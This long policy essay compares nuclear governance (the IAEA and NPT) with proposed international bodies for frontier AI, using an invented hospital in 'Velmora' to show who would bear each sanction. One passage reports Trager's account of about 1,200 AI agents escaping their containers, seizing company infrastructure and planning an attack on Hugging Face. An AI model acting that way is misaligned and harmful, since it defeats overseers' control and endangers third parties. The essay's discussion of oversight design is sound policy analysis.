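The Board has grown from 23 seats to 35, but the latest enlargement has been stuck since 1999. It would create a Board of 43, with 18 designated members and 25 elected ones, raising the designated share from 37% to 42%. Two-thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. Fewer than two countries a year have accepted, while new members have raised the requirement from 96 in 2007. The General Conference must also approve, by a 90% majority, a list that assigns every state to a region. No such list exists, partly because Arab governments would not accept Israel in the Middle Eastern group.

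The regional groups decide whom to admit, and a state outside all of them cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan tried for more than 30 years to join one, and the Far East group admitted it only after it announced in 2025 that it would contest a seat the Philippines expected to win. Twelve members still have no region. Iran has complained since 2015 of the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technically advanced states. The United States and Britain defend the present arrangement. Mayhew finds that developing countries have usually pressed for expansion and developed ones have usually resisted it.

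### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article I, reprinted in the IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), these five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. All other parties promise not to acquire them.

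Under the 1957 statute, a country accepted inspectors in exchange for help. Article III of the treaty instead requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on its peaceful nuclear material, whether or not the agency supplied any of it, as the Greek newspaper To Vima explains. The treaty does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states. In return, Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), confirms the right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline.

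The five weapon states gained most clearly, because the treaty recognised their arsenals and restrained their potential rivals. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. So do India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, though other parties dispute whether that withdrawal was valid. Far more countries could build a bomb than the nine that have one. The treaty is only one reason for that, since many countries also rely on an ally's weapons.

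Countries without weapons gained some assurance that inspectors were watching their neighbours, and a claim on civil technology. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. But roughly 190 states belong to the treaty, and the right to a reactor is worth little to a country that cannot afford one. Some countries that can afford one also feel cheated. Iran Daily, a newspaper owned by Iran's government, complains that states without nuclear weapons are treated with suspicion when they pursue the peaceful technology the treaty promises them. Iran is a party to the dispute, but India had made a similar charge before the agency existed.

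### What carries over to AI

AI depends on a scarce physical ingredient, as atomic energy did. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which found that only 30 countries hosted public cloud regions with the type of chip that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The gap is wider in computing performance, with about three-quarters of the total for the world's large AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China. An inspector can count chips and visit a data centre. Training a frontier model takes many chips running for a long time, so Baruch's reasoning about unlicensed plants could apply to AI. A large training run outside the permitted sites would itself be evidence of a violation.

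In 2025, however, US prosecutors broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Ideas can also leak. In another study that Hatz covers, Ord points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and infers that rivals would stay close behind an AI laboratory with equally strict security.

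### Where the comparison breaks down

The IAEA's accounting works because uranium can be in only one place at a time. If ten kilograms are missing from a store, the inventory won't match the records. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory at the developer's site would not reveal the theft. The Board's main sanction, a demand for the return of materials, would also accomplish little, because a country could copy the weights before returning them. Gomes notes that free software already runs smaller open-weight models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can see them.

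Civil and dangerous products are also much harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country with reactor fuel usually has to enrich or reprocess it to make material for a bomb, and inspectors watch for those steps. AI may have no such step, since Anthropic's Fable and Mythos differ only in safeguards that can be removed. An agency that gave a hospital in a poorer country the weights of a model like Fable would also be giving it the hazardous version. An AI body modelled on Article IV would probably have to offer weaker models, or offer use without the weights.

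A supplier that lets others use a model without giving them the weights has a kind of control that the IAEA never had. A recipient of uranium still has it after a dispute, but the host of a closed service can cut a customer off, which makes violations easier to punish. The customer is then left with nothing, as Anthropic's foreign customers found on 12 June.

Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than critics of the analogy sometimes suggest. The US government owned the bombs and the plants in 1946, while companies now own the leading AI models. But states could still sign a treaty and enforce it on their own companies, as they do with private reactor operators, and the June suspension showed that Washington can compel a developer quickly. The harder question is whether Washington and Beijing would allow inspectors into their own companies' laboratories. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development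 official, thinks they might. He argues that the IAEA looked just as impossible in 1953, and that the superpowers built it because they came to prefer "mutual visibility" to secrecy.

But the statute did not require either superpower to open its weapons plants, and the treaty also exempted them. Inspections applied mainly to countries without the bomb. The United States and China, which build most of the frontier models, are in the position of the weapon states, so an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would most naturally inspect every country except those two. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They expect no comparable AI agreement until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

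## How would a body that trades access for compliance work?

In June, there was no rule that Anthropic's foreign customers could have followed to keep their service. A body that trades access for compliance would set such a rule, but proposals differ on what to withhold from countries that don't comply. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would withhold the use of frontier models. Trager (2026) would cut off trade in AI products and the inputs for making them, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would withhold advanced chips.

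To see whom each penalty would affect, suppose that a public hospital in Velmora, an invented middle-income country, rents a frontier model from an American company to check prescriptions against patients' records and draft letters to family doctors. The hospital guards its data well and has never misused the model. But the international body refuses to certify Velmora because the country has no regulator that can make AI companies report serious incidents.

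### Altman's US-led forum

Altman published his plan in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, the day Fable 5 returned. Two weeks earlier, he and other AI executives had met the G7 leaders in France and discussed common standards for advanced models. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his outline of a forum that would set accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

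A country would have to accept the common rules before it could join, according to the Greek news site ot.gr, and companies there would also need regular certification to keep using the most advanced models. In return, members would get stable access, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”*. Stability mattered that week because Anthropic's two newest models had just spent 18 days offline worldwide, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

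The forum would also supervise the companies that build the models. It would include government representatives, independent technical experts and others, and Altman wrote that it could guard against the commercial pressures behind an unsafe race. He argued that citizens and their elected representatives should set the rules, rather than a few companies in San Francisco. His company would still gain from the plan, because a certificate that Washington honoured would protect its foreign sales from another sudden order.

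OpenAI's first design would have regulated developers without giving anyone access to a model for complying or taking it away for refusing. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a body like the IAEA that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. It would oversee only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, so companies and open-source projects could build weaker models without licences. The three men expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily before individual countries put it into law.

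On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He suggested linking the US testing centre, CAISI, with other countries' AI safety institutes. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* reported that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept a Chinese role in setting the rules.

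In June OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* described the United States as "particularly well positioned" to help shape global governance, partly because its government has classified intelligence that no company can match. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable American models but "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI thus opposed a gatekeeper for American releases shortly before its chief executive proposed one for foreign users.

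Its September proposals were looser. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for compatible international ways of measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop, and argued that the United States must first set credible standards at home. A fuller proposal followed on 21 September. It covered three subjects:

- measuring how much AI research happens without people
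- deciding which automated research should trigger immediate human review
- reporting incidents on a common scale of severity

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, quotes the company's assurance that these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. The summary in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* mentions no penalty for a government that declines. But in a passage reproduced in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*, OpenAI warned that the United States' existing networks of allies might weaken if it failed to lead.

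The two plans could fit together, with the September standards as the rules and July's access as the reward. Somebody would then have to judge whether a country had really adopted the standards, and reports of the July article leave out most of what a government would want to know about that judge before joining:

- who would decide that a country had broken the rules, and by what majority
- how much notice the country would get, and where it could appeal
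- whether members would receive only the public version of a model or also restricted ones such as Mythos 5
- whether Anthropic, Google and other developers would have to honour a certificate
- whether Washington would give up its power to suspend a model in certified countries

The hospital in Velmora could not qualify, however good its own record, because of the decision about its country. The American company would have to withdraw its most advanced model. The hospital might keep an older one, as Anthropic's customers did in June, and pharmacists would check more prescriptions by hand. Anthropic's customers waited less than three weeks, but the hospital would wait until Velmora had passed a law and staffed a regulator, which could take years. Patients and staff would bear the consequences first, and the developer would lose a subscription. The ministers who failed to regulate would face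 consequences only if voters blamed them.

Critics object mainly to the American lead. ECO sees a tension between Altman's promise to democratise AI and the central role he gives the United States. In Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, the official who oversaw UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI argues that the Trump administration considers strong AI governance unworkable and limits foreign access because of its rivalry with China. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes the American approach as executive power and corporate blueprints, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote". On this view, Velmora could build its regulator, meet every standard and still lose access to the model over an unrelated dispute with Washington.

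Altman argues that the alternative is worse, because he expects governments without a shared framework to impose their own restrictions and split the world into separate systems. This argument has some merit, since the US government can already cut off foreigners' access to a model, and a published standard would at least give countries grounds for complaint that nobody had on 12 June. But the argument works only if the United States also accepts limits, and the reported plan imposes none. The forum's sanction would not affect the United States anyway, because a country that builds its own frontier models does not need anyone's certificate to use them. SiliconANGLE reports that Brookings Institution analysts urged the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the agreement was enforceable.

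### How the Financial Action Task Force makes states comply

A trade penalty could reach even the countries that build frontier models, because their companies buy machines, memory and materials from abroad. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made this argument in Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026, using the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as his example. The FATF sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its founders created it without a treaty in 1989 by adding a short paragraph to a G7 summit declaration, with the backing of the French and American leaders.

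The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators stop dirty money, but does not inspect banks itself. It puts countries that fall short on a "grey list" or, in worse cases, a "black list", and requires participating states to scrutinize transactions involving blacklisted countries more closely. Most of the pressure on listed countries comes from banks. A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer could face fines in the billions of dollars and could lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars, so many banks decide the risk isn't worth it and leave listed countries. Trager writes that grey-listed countries face higher costs and less investment, while blacklisted countries lose most of their connection to the world's financial system.

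The threat has spread the FATF's rules far beyond its members. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, but about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It can also act fast. For example, it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, also prefers finance to nuclear weapons as a model for AI. Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, rejects the nuclear comparison partly because private companies build AI. She calls the FATF system "far from perfect" but credits it with changing behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification. She helped to write the standards she is assessing. She would go further than the FATF by having independent panels assess AI companies as well as states.

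### Trager's standards body

Trager would copy the FATF's method in five steps:

1. Governments create the body through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers.
2. Members agree on safety standards for AI.
3. Each member writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulators apply them to companies.
4. The body reviews the laws, certifies countries that meet the standards and publicly lists those that do not.
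5. Members trade AI technology only with countries that pass.

The standards might forbid companies to deploy models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They might require states to subject their developers to monitoring and outside safety evaluations. They might also allow AI to improve itself only under strict supervision, with people able to stop the process. Checking whether a country has adopted the standards would be easy because laws are public. For example, the body could find out whether the United States makes companies report AI incidents by reading American statutes and executive orders, without on-site inspections.

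Members could refuse to import AI products whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries, and refuse to export chips, cloud computing and the most capable models to those countries. In Trager's examples, the Netherlands could withhold its lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, Germany its precision optics, South Korea its memory, and Japan and Taiwan the materials that chip factories need. No single country makes everything an AI industry needs, so he thinks the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the two on the pace of development, but believes that governments could set up a standards body within months.

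The idea updates a certification plan from 2023. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulators, and leave companies and projects to those regulators. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Developers' home governments should find this plan easier to accept than inspection by an international agency, because company secrets would stay with national officials.

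With any trade sanction, each state would like the others to enforce it while its own companies keep selling. The 2023 plan deals with this weakness more fully than the 2026 article does. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, once states have had some time to prepare. A country that kept selling chips to an uncertified neighbour would then risk its own certificate, so states would have to cooperate to avoid imposing the sanction rather than, as usual, to impose it.

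The organisation could help poorer states by monitoring companies for any government that asked, so a small country would not need to build the whole capacity itself. Under the proposal, the same organisation, or a separate one, would also share safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits. The certificate would not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as its armed forces, which leaves out a large part of government use.

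In this system Velmora would appear on a published list, and the hospital could lose access even if no order mentioned hospitals. Members might still allow medical uses, but the company that rents out the model would have to satisfy its own regulator that every customer in Velmora was acceptable. Because a single hospital brings in little money, the company might close the account, as banks do with customers in listed countries. The listing would also hurt people who never used a frontier model. A Velmoran firm that sells appointment software with AI in it could lose its customers abroad, and chipmakers and cloud companies in member states would lose sales.

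Velmora would at least know what to do. Its parliament could pass the missing law and point to the text, and under the 2023 plan its government could ask the organisation to monitor local companies until Velmora had trained its own regulators. The hospital would probably wait less time than under Altman's forum, whose conditions for readmission nobody has described. A body that copied the FATF's grey list could reduce the harm further, because the hospital would face higher costs before it lost the service.

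A review of laws can miss what happens inside a company. Trager describes about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents that escaped their digital containers, took over part of the company's infrastructure and planned an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A review of American statutes would not have revealed this. He would therefore have the body collect data from the companies that supply computing power, and make agreements under which leading developers share information directly. He also notes that under a standards body, companies would not face international inspectors, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of its members to accept. The great powers may accept this looser check now but would probably refuse a stricter one.

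The reply is reasonable, but it depends on members being willing to list a powerful country. Federal testing of frontier models in the United States is voluntary, and only some states have their own safety laws. A strict reviewer might refuse to certify the United States under its current rules. Members would then have to stop buying from the country that supplies most of them with frontier models, or admit that the list was only for smaller countries. FATF members can cut off a blacklisted country with little harm to themselves because few of them depend on its banks, but losing access to American AI would hurt them much more.

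### Belfield's agency and the Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, proposed using access to the most advanced chips as the reward for compliance. Countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import these chips, which suppliers can count and customs officers can stop at a border. The plan has layers that he expected to take years or decades to put in place.

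The bottom layer is national law. When Belfield wrote in 2024, some countries already required companies to report large training runs, and he would extend this duty in stages. A developer would first have to submit a risk assessment before training, and might later need the regulator's approval. It would have to protect its weights from theft by increasingly capable attackers. Data centres would report how their chips were being used, and independent testers would examine each model before release. A company that refused would not be allowed to gather enough chips for a frontier model, so access would reward compliance within countries as well as between them.

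An International AI Agency would harmonise these national systems and check that governments ran them properly. Like the IAEA, it would both promote research and shared benefits and watch for violations. Belfield thought it could grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, starting with joint model tests and moving on to monitoring and trial inspections of data centres.

The Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency its leverage. Each advanced chip would get a unique number and an entry in a registry. Auditors would track chips from owner to owner and make random checks, and later chips might have built-in security features. Belfield describes a way to check a data centre remotely, which Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns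 whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work, which protects the owner's secrets.

Many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips and the equipment used to make them have only one to three firms, by Belfield's count, while the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Very large training runs are also hard to hide. He estimated that a run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computing power that trained GPT-4, and would need tens of millions of chips and about as much electricity as a city of a million people.

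If the agency refused Velmora, the hospital would notice nothing at first, because its model runs on chips in another country and the agreement restricts chip imports, not the use of services. But if Velmora later wanted to keep its patients' records at home, it would need chips for a national data centre, and running a large model for many users takes advanced ones. It would have to make do with older chips, buy more of them, or keep sending the records abroad. The refusal would affect Velmora's universities and start-ups before its patients, and foreign chipmakers would lose an order. Belfield's penalty is therefore the mildest of the three for a hospital that rents its AI, but it is harsher for a country that hopes to run its own.

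Its slowness would also give Velmora's government less reason to hurry. Some critics doubt that chips provide much leverage. Within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls on China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* concludes that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, accepts that chip controls help to limit who reaches the frontier, but thinks they do little to stop less advanced AI from spreading, especially as open-weight models multiply and people learn to run them on less hardware.

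Belfield's case depends on more computing power continuing to produce better models. He concedes that his plan would be much less attractive if that stopped being true, or if better methods let developers train with less. The evidence since 2024 is mixed. Chinese developers remain short of chips, which has apparently kept their training runs small. But the Perfil essay describes Chinese models up to Kimi K3 as closing in on the best American systems, often at much lower cost. Refusing chips to a country may therefore limit the size of its training runs more than the abilities of its models.

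A country's response also depends on its industry. Unlike Velmora, China could spend heavily on making its own chips. The chip agreement would put the most pressure on small countries that have no prospect of building a frontier model, and the least on the rivals whose secret training runs it is meant to prevent.

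## How would a body that tests models before release work?

A testing body would examine each new frontier model before launch and, if it had the power, keep a dangerous one off the market, even in well-governed countries. The bodies that Altman, Trager and Belfield propose would instead judge countries, so a hospital's access would depend on its government's laws.

The heads of two rival companies published the best-known plans. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a federal agency with the legal power to block a model. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that both men, like Altman, want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

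### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis based his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US securities firms, licenses the people who work in them and watches trading for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

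He published the plan on 14 July, two weeks after Washington lifted its controls on Fable 5. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called the government's treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratories and European officials, and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Its work, as Hassabis describes it in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would go in this order:

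1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as frontier-class, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights are open or closed.
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers look for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
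4. At first the developer takes part voluntarily. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
5. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical weakness that comes to light.

Hassabis proposes revising the tests perhaps every three months. The laboratories would help write the early tests, but the body would later write secret tests of its own. Benchmarks would also identify capable models that fell below a computing threshold. Models below the frontier, including most from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

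Under the essay's plan, the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis went further in the Axios interview and described a board with an independent majority, which the written plan does not include. That majority would be drawn from winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and similar experts, who would sit beside people from industry and government. An independent majority matters because most of the board's money would come from the companies under test, which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

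Suppose the maker of Heron, the invented model from the waterworks example, submits a new version on 1 September for launch on 1 October. The testers get past its filter, and Heron writes the attack on the valves. In the voluntary phase, the developer would read the result and decide for itself whether to launch. In the compulsory phase, the developer could not sell the new Heron in the United States until the model passed, and the programming student would keep using the old version.

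The hospital in Velmora might still get the new version, because the requirement covers only the US market. The developer's own staff could also keep using it. Hassabis does not explain whether a limited release counts. Mythos Preview reached about 200 organisations without going on general sale, so a rule that applied only to public launches would not have covered the model that started the debate.

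He also doesn't explain how a developer could challenge a wrong decision. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. A close copy of FINRA would presumably offer something similar, but he doesn't mention appeals or specify a failing score. He also doesn't say whether a developer could go ahead with a release on day 31 if the testers were still working.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, although Elon Musk of xAI called it only "a good starting point for discussions". A published procedure would protect these companies from another sudden order, as Altman's certificates would. Critics quoted by TechCentral expect Washington to keep its control over access, with a smoother way to exercise it.

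A foreign developer's reasons for taking part are much less clear. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* finds only one incentive in the plan, access to American customers. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country, without American leadership. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from wide access rather than technical barriers.

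Testing rules would be harder to enforce on open-weight models. A US rule could stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model that had skipped the tests, but people could still download it from a server abroad. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models that no government could control could have dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and nuclear matters. He also expects risks from closed models, but the body would have much more effect on those because their developers need American customers.

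### Amodei's agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he used to ask for less. In 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell in what form, so a law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose their safety procedures. Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws changed his mind, and he now compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or used.

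He models the body on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified outside tester would examine each covered AI model for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable danger, the government could block the model's release or reverse it, though it could not recall open weights.

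Anthropic's summary of its proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, and whose developers earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. A small laboratory with a very capable model would be exempt, whereas Hassabis's benchmarks would cover it. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

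Amodei would also limit the agency to the four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its full framework, Anthropic asks for "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards on the agency's rule-making. Judicial safeguards imply a role for the courts, and Anthropic was not offered that in June.

According to Axios, Amodei and Hassabis disagree mainly about who has the final say. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it opens, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary testing by a body outside government. Hassabis's plan could start sooner because voluntary testing doesn't require an act of Congress. Amodei's would bind companies that don't want to take part, which are the ones a safety rule most needs to reach.

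David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed the agency as "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. In posts quoted by Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the US would be at a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Fortune responds that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

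The queue is a serious objection. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so testing each for 30 days, one after another, would have taken three of those months. Amodei's essay also contains some evidence for Sacks. Amodei complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and warns that AI could overwhelm the system with new candidates. But he thinks AI itself deserves more caution than its products, because its dangers are new and arrive quickly.

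A deadline for testing would shorten the queue, but somebody would have to decide what happens when testers miss it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined this problem in a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could launch if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Roughly five laboratories work at the frontier, so it suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new market of private ones. That is probably right for now, and the queue also looks manageable if Congress pays for enough testers.

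### From release to training

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked Congress for more than he had wanted in June. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) set out his five principles:

- Developers assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of selling it.
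- Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out compulsory tests.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
- The government can stop the training or use of a model whose abilities pass set limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards.

A test at release keeps a dangerous model from the public but lets the developer's staff keep using it, perhaps to build an even stronger one. The waiting period would restrict the developer as well. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment.

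Amodei wants the rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that obeyed them would still be liable for harm they caused. He would combine the rules with stricter controls on China, blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote use of data centres from there. He argues that a longer American lead gives developers time to be careful. The controls would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and some users in China would lose access to compute in exchange for safety tests in which they had no say.

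The proposal has critics on both sides. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Democratic congressman Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's best practice "still woefully inadequate" and thinks the company's strategy spurs its rivals to race.

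### The leaders' call and the Paris Call

A US agency would decide for Americans and, in practice, for many foreigners who rely on American models. Several governments have asked for an international institution instead. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland published the official text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland.

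Most of the signatories lead European countries, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed, the last three through their foreign ministers. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as notable absences. The companies behind Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi all have their headquarters in countries that did not sign. The coalition has the leverage over Dutch and German chip equipment that Trager describes, but the call does not mention trade.

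The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

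The Jakarta Post describes these as binding measures, which overstates them. The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, about protocols that the companies would write themselves. Convening states would start talks between governments, but the text gives the institution no power to refuse a model. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any global testing system. The call asks for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, a concern it shares with Altman's forum.

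UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the statement on the day it appeared, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 23 November he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

Between those dates, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, which had not signed the September statement, signed this one, and Canada signed both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so each company can still decide when a test is appropriate and what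 to do about a bad result.

### The pledge that Washington adopted

President Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had already rejected pre-emptive regulation in New York in September. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked there for a single set of global principles and standards. On 29 September Trump and six company heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included promises of internal controls, outside auditors and board committees.

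Trump called the voluntary AI safety accord he signed with six tech companies "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026), but it sets no consequences for a company that breaks it. The companies' controls are supposed to cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, but an auditor checks only whether the controls work as the company intended. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies can "define what counts as safety". The signatories conceded that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time (passage reproduced in Republic World, *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*).

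Under the accord, only the developer can block a release. Developers sometimes do, and OpenAI cancelled one of its models over safety concerns the day before the signing. Amodei signed the accord and praised it, but argued two months later that a single company breaking a voluntary promise could endanger the public. The other plans differ from the accord, and from one another, mostly in who else could block a release.

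| Proposal | What it could refuse | On what test | Within what time | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Nothing at first; later, deployment in the US market | Tests for hacking, biology, other high-risk abilities and deception | Model submitted up to 30 days before release | None named |
| Amodei's agency | Release, and since November also training and internal use | Outside tests for four risks, and limits on abilities that outrun safeguards | No testing deadline in the June essay; a 60 to 90 day wait before a model helps build its successors | Judicial safeguards, without details |
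| Institution in the leaders' call | Nothing; it could convene states | Capability thresholds that states have yet to agree | None set | None named |
| Paris Call | Nothing | Outside testing "where appropriate" | None set | None needed, since companies decide |
| White House accord | Nothing; each company decides for itself | The company's own controls, which an outside auditor checks | None for individual releases | None needed, since companies decide |

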